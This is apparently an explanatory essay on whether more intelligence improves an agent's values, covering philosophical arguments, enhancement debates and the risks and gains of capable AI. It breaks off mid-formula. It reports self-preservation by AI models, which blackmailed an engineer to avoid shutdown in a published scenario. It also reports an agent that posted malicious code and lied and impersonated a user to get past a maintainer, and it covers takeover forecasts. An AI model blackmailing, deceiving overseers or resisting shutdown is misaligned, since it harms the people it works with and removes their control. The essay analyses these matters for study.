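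Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that such a person could plan well. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the story, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital and outwit her own attempts to escape. Some strange goals do seem to make an agent less effective, but only if they set the agent against itself. Counting sand doesn't do this, because a sand counter wants the same thing every day.

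In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous could also question its goals. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. To threaten anyone, it has to think about more than the board. It might realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They see no reason why a program that can think this broadly couldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. People often do this. An adult playing chess with a child, for example, may decide that the game should be fun for both of them and let the child win.

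They accept that a system with only instrumental skill could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

An AI agent could certainly consider changing its goal, but it might have no reason to do so. As Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the agent needs some standard for comparing the alternatives, and its current goal is the standard it has. An agent that wants paperclips and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its goal. A rare exception would be if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the agent switched, and promised it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. Häggström thinks people change their aims more easily because they don't know clearly what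 their aims are.

By the same reasoning, greater intelligence need not make good values worse, which is why Turner expected to stay loyal to his brother however intelligent he became. The orthogonality thesis therefore gives no reason to expect the friend's values to get worse.

Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one clear final goal, and current AI models don't seem to have one. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares's prediction that the first powerful AI minds will be a tangle without a separate, clearly defined goal. Such a mind's eventual goals would depend on how it settled its internal conflicts. It would probably revise its goals, as Müller and Cannon expect, but the revision wouldn't necessarily improve them. Carlsmith also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk,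 who explains that an agent with a false belief about the world can learn when its predictions fail, but a bad goal produces no comparable failure. This is probably the best reason to think that intelligence corrects errors in understanding much more reliably than errors in values.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Moral realists believe there are objective moral truths. According to a strong form of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If both views are correct and people can discover moral truths, a superintelligence should discover them too and be motivated to act on them.

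Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean toward realism, and 41% accept or lean toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung doesn't think the argument works even if both views are correct. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a professor wrote excellent papers on ethics but had no desire to behave well, an internalist would say that the professor didn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong. Similarly, if an AI explained why killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist could only say that the AI's explanation wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

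Dung also discusses a more modest suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests may depend on each other, so an AI would normally acquire both together. This suggestion is more relevant to Worley's missing premise because it is about what usually happens. Dung replies that developers can already train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless score in a video game. He leaves open whether they could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence that way.

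Petersen's own case for optimism begins with how hard it is to specify a goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague, because it leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left to hold. Nobody can program all the answers in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is, and he thinks learning a final goal means reasoning about it. The AI would look for the interpretation that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

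The AI would also have to work with future versions and copies of itself, so its own goals would become harder to distinguish from those of other agents. Petersen thinks it would treat its designers as earlier agents in the same series, and try to work out why they wanted paperclips. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the AI would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which is close to what ethics requires of people.

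The first part of this argument has held up well, since developers now train models on examples instead of writing out their goals. The last step is the weakest, because an agent can work hard to find out what someone wants without caring about anyone else, as a lawyer may do for a client. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligence will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and his argument doesn't cover an AI with a goal simple enough to program directly.

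### Are more intelligent people better behaved?

The evidence on educated leaders is too mixed to settle whether greater intelligence improves values, but laboratory games are easier to interpret. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested volunteers' abstract reasoning, then had the higher and lower scorers play a game in separate groups.

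The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each chose to cooperate or defect. They earned 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another.

Higher and lower scorers cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then became almost universal among the higher scorers but fell among the lower scorers. When the chance of another round was only 50%, however, the two groups behaved alike.

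The payoffs help explain this. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a pair plays four rounds on average, so two cooperators expect 192 units each. A player who defects from the start, and whose partner defects from the second round on, expects 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. With a 50% chance of continuing, the average is two rounds, and the advantage of cooperating shrinks from 67 units to 21.

The higher scorers seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them, which doesn't mean they cared more about their partners. This suggests that even a selfish agent may treat others well as it becomes more intelligent. But partners in this game could retaliate, and an AI much more powerful than the people around it would have less reason to fear retaliation.

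Intelligence might even make some errors worse, by helping people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a study of 1,111 Americans. Some participants saw these results for a skin cream and had to say whether it helped:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
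| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream looks helpful because 223 is the largest number in the table, but 75% of those who used it improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Other participants saw the same kind of table about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. They read it correctly more often when the right answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among people with poor number skills and 45 among people with good ones. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people who are good with numbers check the arithmetic mainly when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

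Later studies haven't confirmed the difference between the two groups. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and partisan reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. On present evidence, being good with numbers probably neither increases partisan reasoning nor prevents it.

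### Would ordinary good values survive great power?

The friend in Shah's puzzle doesn't need better values if their present ones are good enough. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubted in 2018 that anyone's values are good enough. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those in their training, and Dai saw no reason why human values should be different. He thought people might behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations.

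He gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. Most people have no reliable instinct about whether it would be wrong for the player to switch the game off, or whether saving it first helps if the player never intends to load it again. Leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe answer, because the computer might do more good if used for something else.

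Dai thinks that even an AI that sincerely wants to help could push people into situations where their judgement fails. It might give them power faster than their moral judgement can develop. While trying to find out what they want most, it might come across options that attract them only because their judgement fails, such as a far more addictive video game. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

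Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick judgements to be horribly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but thought that careful reasoning could often detect the problem. Dai replied that careful reasoning also goes wrong, as in cults and conspiracy theories. Another commenter trusted gut feelings more than reflection, because the feeling that mass killing is wrong can stop someone whose grand theory of society leads them to favour it. Dai came to see gut feelings and reflection as checks on each other.

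This is a problem for the friend who becomes ten times as intelligent. Their reasoning would improve, but their gut feelings might not, so one of the checks would be weaker just when they had many more options. But a thoughtful friend would know this and could avoid drastic steps where they didn't trust themselves.

Many writers on AI risk believe that an agent that optimizes the whole future for slightly wrong values will produce something almost worthless. Carlsmith worries that this argument applies to differences between people too. Yudkowsky thinks a future without boredom, in which people repeat one perfect experience forever, would have lost nearly all its value. Some of Carlsmith's friends hold moral views on which such a future would be acceptable. If the argument is right, Yudkowsky and those friends are as dangerous to each other as an AI that wants paperclips.

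Such differences are hard to see in familiar cases. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city before running to opposite ends of the region. Nearly every theory recommends giving to charity, but someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who only wants to prevent suffering would do very different things with a galaxy, since an empty one contains no suffering. Many people also care mostly about themselves and their families, and reflection might not change that.

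Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument's full implication, which is that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even the person they will be after reading another book. He thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer, and that several steps in the argument are doubtful. One reply is that people would agree if they thought about their values for long enough, but he points out that nobody has shown this.

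Worley can be consistent here because he expects the friend to make things worse. But anyone who thinks that small errors in values make AI catastrophic, and that a superintelligent human would be fine, has to explain why the same errors are harmless in humans. One possible explanation is that people mostly value the same things to different degrees, while an AI might leave something out entirely. Another is that no one has ever been able to optimize the whole world unopposed. If that is what has kept people safe from each other, keeping power divided may matter more than finding an agent with exactly the right values.

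### Can developers train good values into AI?

Today's models clearly understand a good deal about human values, since they can explain at length why blackmail is wrong, but that doesn't guarantee they will refrain from it. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time.

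*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of older Claude models. Training a model on examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the test improved its score on the test, but not its results on separate audits of its behavior.

In another approach, the model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although the model itself was not under pressure in these examples, its misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test. When the scenarios were the same, examples that explained the reasons for good behavior had roughly a fourfold advantage over examples that only showed it.

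The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). Combined with stories about AIs that behave well, these documents reduced misbehavior more than threefold, although they were unrelated to the test scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. If so, intelligence may improve values indirectly, because a model has to understand a reason to apply it to a new case. This would support Shah's position only when developers teach good reasons, since a capable model might learn bad ones just as easily.

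Every Claude model released from Haiku 4.5 until the study's publication scored zero on the blackmail test. This result is less impressive because the scenario was famous and newer models may have read about it. Good scores on the test also didn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

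Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in its *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result.

The two accounts are compatible because some training carries over to new situations, as the advice did, but much of it doesn't. Developers usually find out what carries over by testing the model in situations unlike its training. They can't test the situations that worry Dai most, in which an agent has far more power than any agent before it.

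## If more capability is harmful, would less be better?

If nobody can test an agent at an unprecedented level of power, a cautious person might prefer to keep agents weak. Shah asked Worley how far he would take this reasoning. If the world would be worse off with a friend ten times smarter, would it be better off with a friend ten times dumber? Or would twice as smart be fine, with the harm starting somewhere above that? Shah thought it would be really shocking if people already had exactly the best level of intelligence.

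### The Reversal Test

Philosophers call this kind of challenge the Reversal Test. Bostrom and Ord proposed it in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for debates about human enhancement. Many people think that even a medically safe way of raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask them to consider lowering it instead. Anyone who thinks that would also be bad has to explain why the present level is better than both a higher and a lower one. If they can't, we should suspect *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are.

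The reasoning is that intelligence could take a wide range of values, and very few of them can be local optima, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be quite a coincidence if humanity were at one. People often favor what they already have. In a survey that Bostrom and Ord cite, California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with very reliable service preferred to keep it, and under 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58% preferred their own service and under 6% wanted the more reliable one.

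Someone can oppose both more and less of a capability if they have a good reason to keep it at its current level. Evolution has probably tuned the size of the human heart to the size of the body, so changing it either way would do harm. The burden of switching can also outweigh the benefits, which may be why the United States still doesn't use the metric system. Or a change may risk a large loss for a small gain. Bostrom and Ord don't think any of these reasons justifies keeping intelligence at its current level. Evolution selected for having descendants when food was scarce and a bigger brain needed more of it, and society would bear the burden of the transition only once but keep the benefits.

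Bostrom and Ord add a thought experiment to deal with those costs. Suppose a poison gets into the water and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Most people would accept. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. If it is good to end up smarter this way, they argue, it would also have been good to use the therapy without the poison.

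The story is persuasive about small changes, but Shah's puzzle involves a tenfold change, and Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large ones. Suppose a friend with *k* times their present intelligence adds 6*k* − *k*² units of value to the world. The friend adds 5 units now, but would add only 0.59 at a tenth of their present intelligence and would do 40 units of harm at ten times. Both changes make things worse, but the present level still isn't the best, since the friend would add 9 units at three times their present intelligence. Someone could therefore reject both of Shah's tenfold changes without being biased, but they would still have to say whether a slightly smarter friend would be an improvement.

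Clarke also argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think. Either way, Worley doesn't fail it, because he was willing to say that less intelligence would be safer.

### Would people be safer if they were dumber?

Worley expects more intelligence to bring more agency and more risk, so he thinks humanity would be safer from itself if everyone were dumber, setting aside outside threats such as asteroids. He told Shah that he wasn't claiming people are at the best level of intelligence for any particular purpose.

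Less capability would probably have made humans safer from themselves, since people who had never understood physics could not have built nuclear weapons. But net impact also includes protection from natural threats, which is much of the good that intelligence does. Smallpox, for example, killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it.

Becoming dumber now would also be very different from never having been smart, because the weapons and laboratory viruses would still exist and less able people would be looking after them. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, agree with one of their critics that stupidity, like malice, is dangerous in anyone with access to weapons of mass destruction. So reducing intelligence has transition risks too, and they could easily be worse than the risks of increasing it.

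Worley's next example was chimpanzees. He wrote that they may not live what look to us like very happy lives, but they won't go extinct because one chimp really wanted a lot of bananas. That is right, but chimpanzees are endangered because people hunt them and clear their forests. Their limited intelligence protects them from each other but not from a smarter species. The example is a better argument against creating something much smarter than us than for becoming dumber ourselves.

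Bostrom and Ord use a similar comparison to argue for enhancement. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, science or most other benefits. It couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons either, so the comparison mainly shows how little anyone can predict about a change this large.

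Worley's last argument, which he offered tentatively, was that humans may still be below the level of intelligence at which a species destroys itself, since otherwise we wouldn't be here to discuss it. This relies on a *selection effect*, in which how we get our evidence hides some of the possible outcomes. Someone who examines only the bombers that return from a raid will see few with damaged engines, because most of the planes hit there crashed. Similarly, any species that looks back at its history will find that it has survived, however dangerous that history was.

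Imagine 1,000 planets, each with one species that can build technology. Half of the species are at a safe level of intelligence and have had a 1% chance of destroying themselves by now. The rest are at a dangerous level and have had a 90% chance. About 495 of the safe species and 50 of the dangerous ones survive. If humans are a typical surviving species, the chance that we are at the safe level is 495 out of 545, or 91%. Worley reasons in roughly this way. Others would object that we were bound to find ourselves alive, so our survival is no evidence of which level we are at, and the chance stays at 50%. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to reason in such cases.

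Whichever side is right, the argument doesn't help Worley much. It assumes that a dangerous level of capability exists, but we can't use it to work out whether the next increase would reach that level. We could also be past it already. Even if nuclear weapons had carried a 1% risk of ending humanity every year since 1945, we would have had about a 44% chance of surviving until now.

### One smarter friend or a smarter world?

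Shah guessed that Worley was thinking about relative intelligence, and that Worley would be happiest if his friends were about as smart as he was. So Shah asked instead which changes would improve the world if everyone's intelligence, including Worley's, were raised or lowered by the same factor. Worley wasn't sure how much smarter everyone could safely become, and pointed out that very smart people had built atomic weapons.

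The effect of a change in capability depends heavily on whether one person changes or everyone does, because people catch each other's mistakes. Suppose 10% of a friend's plans contain a harmful flaw and colleagues catch nine flaws in ten. Then 1% of the plans do harm. If the friend becomes much smarter and makes half as many mistakes, but the colleagues can no longer follow the reasoning and catch only four flaws in ten, 3% of the plans do harm. If the colleagues had become smarter too and still caught nine in ten, the figure would be 0.5%.

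Relative intelligence also gives Worley reasonable grounds to reject a change in either direction. Bostrom and Ord note that if someone is about as well off as everyone else, making them better or worse off reduces equality, so the present is a local optimum for equality. The balance of power among friends works similarly. This reasoning doesn't apply when everyone changes together.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on methods of raising human intelligence, makes a similar point about human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He thinks strong moral majorities usually restrain the few people who behave dangerously. Others may be unable to restrain a small group if only that group gets a powerful new ability, but if everyone gets it, the majority also becomes better at restraining people.

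An AI agent that improves while people stay the same is like the friend who changes alone, unless the AI systems that check its work keep up with it.

### When one agent is enough

Equal intelligence doesn't guarantee safety, because a majority can't restrain someone who acts before anyone can object. In 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. One person was enough to cause this, even though many others could have introduced rabbits and hadn't.

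Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this happens even when everybody means well. Suppose *N* agents can each take some action that would in fact do harm. Each judges it independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

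If ten agents each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and that agent is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

| Chance that each agent is wrong | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
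| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

Better judgement moves the world down the table, and more agents move it to the right. Having ten times as many agents cancels out the benefit of making each one ten times less likely to be wrong. Greater intelligence probably does both, because smarter agents foresee more consequences but also discover things that let many others act. Austin needed only a ship and some rabbits, but releasing an engineered virus takes knowledge that few people have yet.

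The table assumes that mistakes are independent. If a thousand copies of one AI model all reach the same decision, the chance that it is wrong stays at 5%, and no copy will disagree with a wrong decision.

Intelligent agents can also allow for the unilateralist's curse. Before acting, each can ask why nobody else has acted, and what it would mean if its own estimate were the highest. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues measure an action's value in units of the typical error in an agent's estimate. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. If two agents can act, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four can act, only if its estimate is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related argument that rational agents with the same aims wouldn't simply follow their own first impressions.

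This supports Shah, since a much smarter friend should be better at noticing when everyone else has declined to act. But the argument applies only to errors in understanding. If the friend thinks other people held back because they want the wrong things, their reluctance gives the friend no reason to hesitate.

A rule can help much more than extra intelligence. If the ten agents agree to act only when most of them are in favor, at least six have to be wrong at once for a bad action to go ahead. With independent errors of 5%, the chance of a bad action falls from 40% to about three in a million. However, if the rule requires all ten to approve an action, and each wrongly rejects good ones 5% of the time, they will block 40% of good actions.

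Deferring to others may have held back a lot of progress in the past. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favor their advice, since much progress came from people who defied almost everyone around them. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in past centuries were so deferential that a little more defiance did them good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them on their concession. It probably matters more whether others can respond afterwards, since people can argue with a dissident's idea for years but could not undo the release of the rabbits.

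### The dispute over enhancing people

Philosophers were having much the same argument about enhancing humans years before AI agents became capable. Persson and Savulescu argue that doing harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many at once. A life also depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them can end it. Smarter scientists would speed up science, which gives more people, perhaps eventually millions, access to greater means of destruction, and some of those people will want to use them.

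Their remedy is to improve people's morals as well, with drugs or genetic changes if education isn't enough. Critics accused them of wanting to stop cognitive enhancement until morals improve. They deny this and say only that scientific progress makes things worse "in one respect" while morals lag behind. They have since gone further and suggested that it may have made things worse overall for roughly the past half-century, as long as people can't handle its most destructive products responsibly.

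Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replies that moral enhancement of this kind would itself need a great deal of new science, which smarter scientists could provide. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that delaying cognitive enhancement would delay moral enhancement too. Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu underestimate the benefits when they compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. The gain may look small to someone healthy and rich, but not to someone whose crops are failing or whose disease has no cure. Refusing to enhance people is also risky if it means nobody finds a way to deal with climate change in time.

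Fenton adds that Persson and Savulescu's argument implies a best level of cognitive ability, above which being cleverer harms people. This looks like the coincidence that Bostrom and Ord find suspicious, but Persson and Savulescu can reply that the safe level depends on how moral people are and would rise if they became more moral. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) doubts that cognitive ability and morality can be separated so neatly, because improving how people think partly means improving them morally.

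This dispute is relevant to only part of Worley's case. Persson and Savulescu worry mostly about people who want to do harm, and Worley's friend doesn't want to harm anyone. But the claim that doing harm is easier than doing good also applies to honest mistakes. For example, a well-meaning person with a scalpel and no training will nearly always injure the patient.

Benson-Tilsen starts from the same claim but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that because harm is easy, people can already do plenty of it without being very clever. Doing good on a large scale requires knowing exactly what to change, so extra intelligence should help more with good than with harm. He seems right about the scalpel, since anyone can injure a person with one but operating takes training. But killing everyone is far harder than killing a few people, and may currently be beyond anyone's ability. A lack of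 knowledge still protects us from the very worst harms, and greater intelligence would reduce that protection.

He gives several other reasons why smarter people would make an AI catastrophe less likely. They might cure diseases and create wealth without AI, which would weaken the case for building it quickly. Some problems allow only one attempt, so people have to solve them by thinking instead of by trial and error. And smarter researchers might see the danger in their own work sooner.

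He then tried to argue against himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, although he doesn't believe all the reasons he lists there. The most worrying is that smarter people would speed up AI research more than they would speed up its regulation. Intelligence supplies the good ideas that research often lacks, but regulation is also slowed by a lack of time and political will, because officials have to understand a danger, persuade others and negotiate. Even if everyone became smarter, researchers could get so far ahead that regulators lost control of them.

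He also worries that higher intelligence might not bring wisdom. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength and self-control would do little damage, but one who had only the strength would be a disaster. One commenter thought there was already evidence of this, since almost none of the millions of people with very high IQs work on the dangers of AI. That is weak evidence, because many of them may have considered the dangers and thought them small, or may prefer other work.

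Another of his reasons answers the Reversal Test directly. Laws, customs and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a fast change in either direction could leave them unable to control dangerous technology. If so, that would explain why the present level works best. Bostrom and Ord would count this as a transition cost, which arises only once. But a single transition could still cause a disaster that nobody survives, and that risk depends heavily on how fast the change comes. Children with enhanced intelligence would need about twenty years to grow up, which would give courts and regulators time to adapt, whereas AI developers release more capable agents every few months.

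## Do the expected gains from more capable AI agents outweigh the risks?

Slowing AI development to give regulators more time would also delay whatever good the agents could do. Some people think millions would die as a result of the delay, while others think that continuing at the present pace could kill everyone.

### Cures and the cost of delay

The best-known case for the benefits is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what could happen if everything went right. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects sufficiently powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

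Amodei argues that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. CRISPR gene editing is one of them. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes this as a sign that such discoveries are held back mostly by a shortage of clever researchers, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments will fail. He is less confident that AI will reduce poverty, but hopes that developing economies could grow by as much as 20% a year, which would double their incomes in under four years.

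In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses similar hopes to argue about how long to delay building superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and aging, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

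Amodei's forecast describes what happens if AI does what people want, so it leaves out errors in the AI's values. He allows for errors in understanding, such as a wrong theory about a protein, which experiments correct. But he also acknowledges the danger of errors in values, and says the risks are the only obstacle to this future. His case for net benefit therefore depends on developers getting an AI's aims roughly right and correcting the remaining errors in time.

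### The risk of losing control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers will fail at this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so a superintelligence would end up with aims nobody chose. It would also prevent anyone from correcting those aims, so people would have to succeed on the first attempt. They want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, including research on better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically enhanced geniuses. They agree with Amodei that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, but disagree with him about whether anyone could choose its aims.

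Paul Christiano is less certain of disaster, but he expects the danger very soon. He helped invent the technique that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, when people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but that it would be terrible even if nobody did.

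He gave no exact figure for the risk. Christiano and Wiblin put it at roughly 50% if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, and Christiano hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. His estimate of the chance that AI progress keeps accelerating has since risen from one half to about two thirds, so his "high risk" is probably somewhat above 15%, still far below the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

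Christiano mainly worries that training rewards models for high scores, which isn't the same as helping people. Field describes one of his examples, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to a real software project to complete its task. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and posed as another user to make the request look reasonable. This looks more like an error in values than an honest mistake, because the agent made an effort to mislead someone.

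He is also pessimistic about correction. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that people will soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check it. He thinks his own organization's research on a better method has a chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. But he believes people can still lower the risk by slowing down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop later if needed.

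### A break-even rule

Suppose a venture brings a gain *G* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, both compared with not attempting it. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the average result is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

so the venture is worthwhile only if

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose the future without advanced AI has a value of 1 and success would raise that value to 1.5, a gain (*G*) of 0.5. If a catastrophe would destroy only the future without advanced AI, the loss (*L*) is 1, and people should accept any risk below 0.5/1.5, or 33%. If *L* is 10, they should accept only risks below 0.5/10.5, or about 5%.

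The larger loss makes sense for someone who thinks AI would mostly bring forward benefits that people would eventually get anyway, because the gain is then temporary, while extinction also deprives every later generation. Christiano's September estimate of 15% would justify going ahead if *L* = 1 but not if *L* = 10. Two people can therefore agree on the level of risk and still disagree about whether to build AI.

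They may also have different catastrophes in mind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from a permanent collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but never regain influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause one of these doesn't show it could cause the others. Someone who cares mainly about comfort might give disempowerment a small *L*, but Christiano clearly wouldn't.

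The rule also leaves out the option of delay. If waiting five years would halve the risk, a venture that passes the test today might still be worth postponing.

### How much is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates *G* for an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when people first use it. The results depend mainly on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra money stops improving a person's life.

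When *γ* is 2, a person's well-being in a given year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is their consumption relative to today's American average. Jones chose the 7 so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which roughly matches what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. An average American today scores 6. Doubling their consumption raises this to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises the score to 6.9, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

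Jones then adds up well-being over the whole future, giving later years less weight. Ordinary growth produces 325 units and the AI's growth produces 341.7. So *G* is only 16.7 while *L* is 325, and people should accept no more than a 4.9% risk. Faster growth adds little here because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway.

Jones calculated the highest acceptable risk for several cases:

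| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 3, infinite wealth isn't worth a 3% chance of extinction, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, along with faster growth, is worth a risk of about 25%. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does. Most of Amodei's case therefore depends on medicine, at least for people in rich countries. A poor person gains much more from extra income and could reasonably accept a greater risk to get it.

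Giving more weight to the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gave later years more weight, with *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if the AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

These calculations assume that a 10% chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people think the chance of everyone dying is worse, and adopting that view would lower all the figures in the table.

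### Does faster growth raise or lower total risk?

Jones assumes that without AI there is no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that people already have dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, so halting technological progress isn't safe.

Suppose today's technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and the world needs 200 years of ordinary progress to reach a safe level. The chance of catastrophe along the way is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 100 years and the chance falls to about 9.5%. If progress stops, the annual risk continues indefinitely, so a catastrophe is eventually certain.

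More generally, let *δ*(*A*) be the yearly risk at technology level *A*, and *s*(*A*) the speed at which the world passes through that level. The chance of surviving forever is
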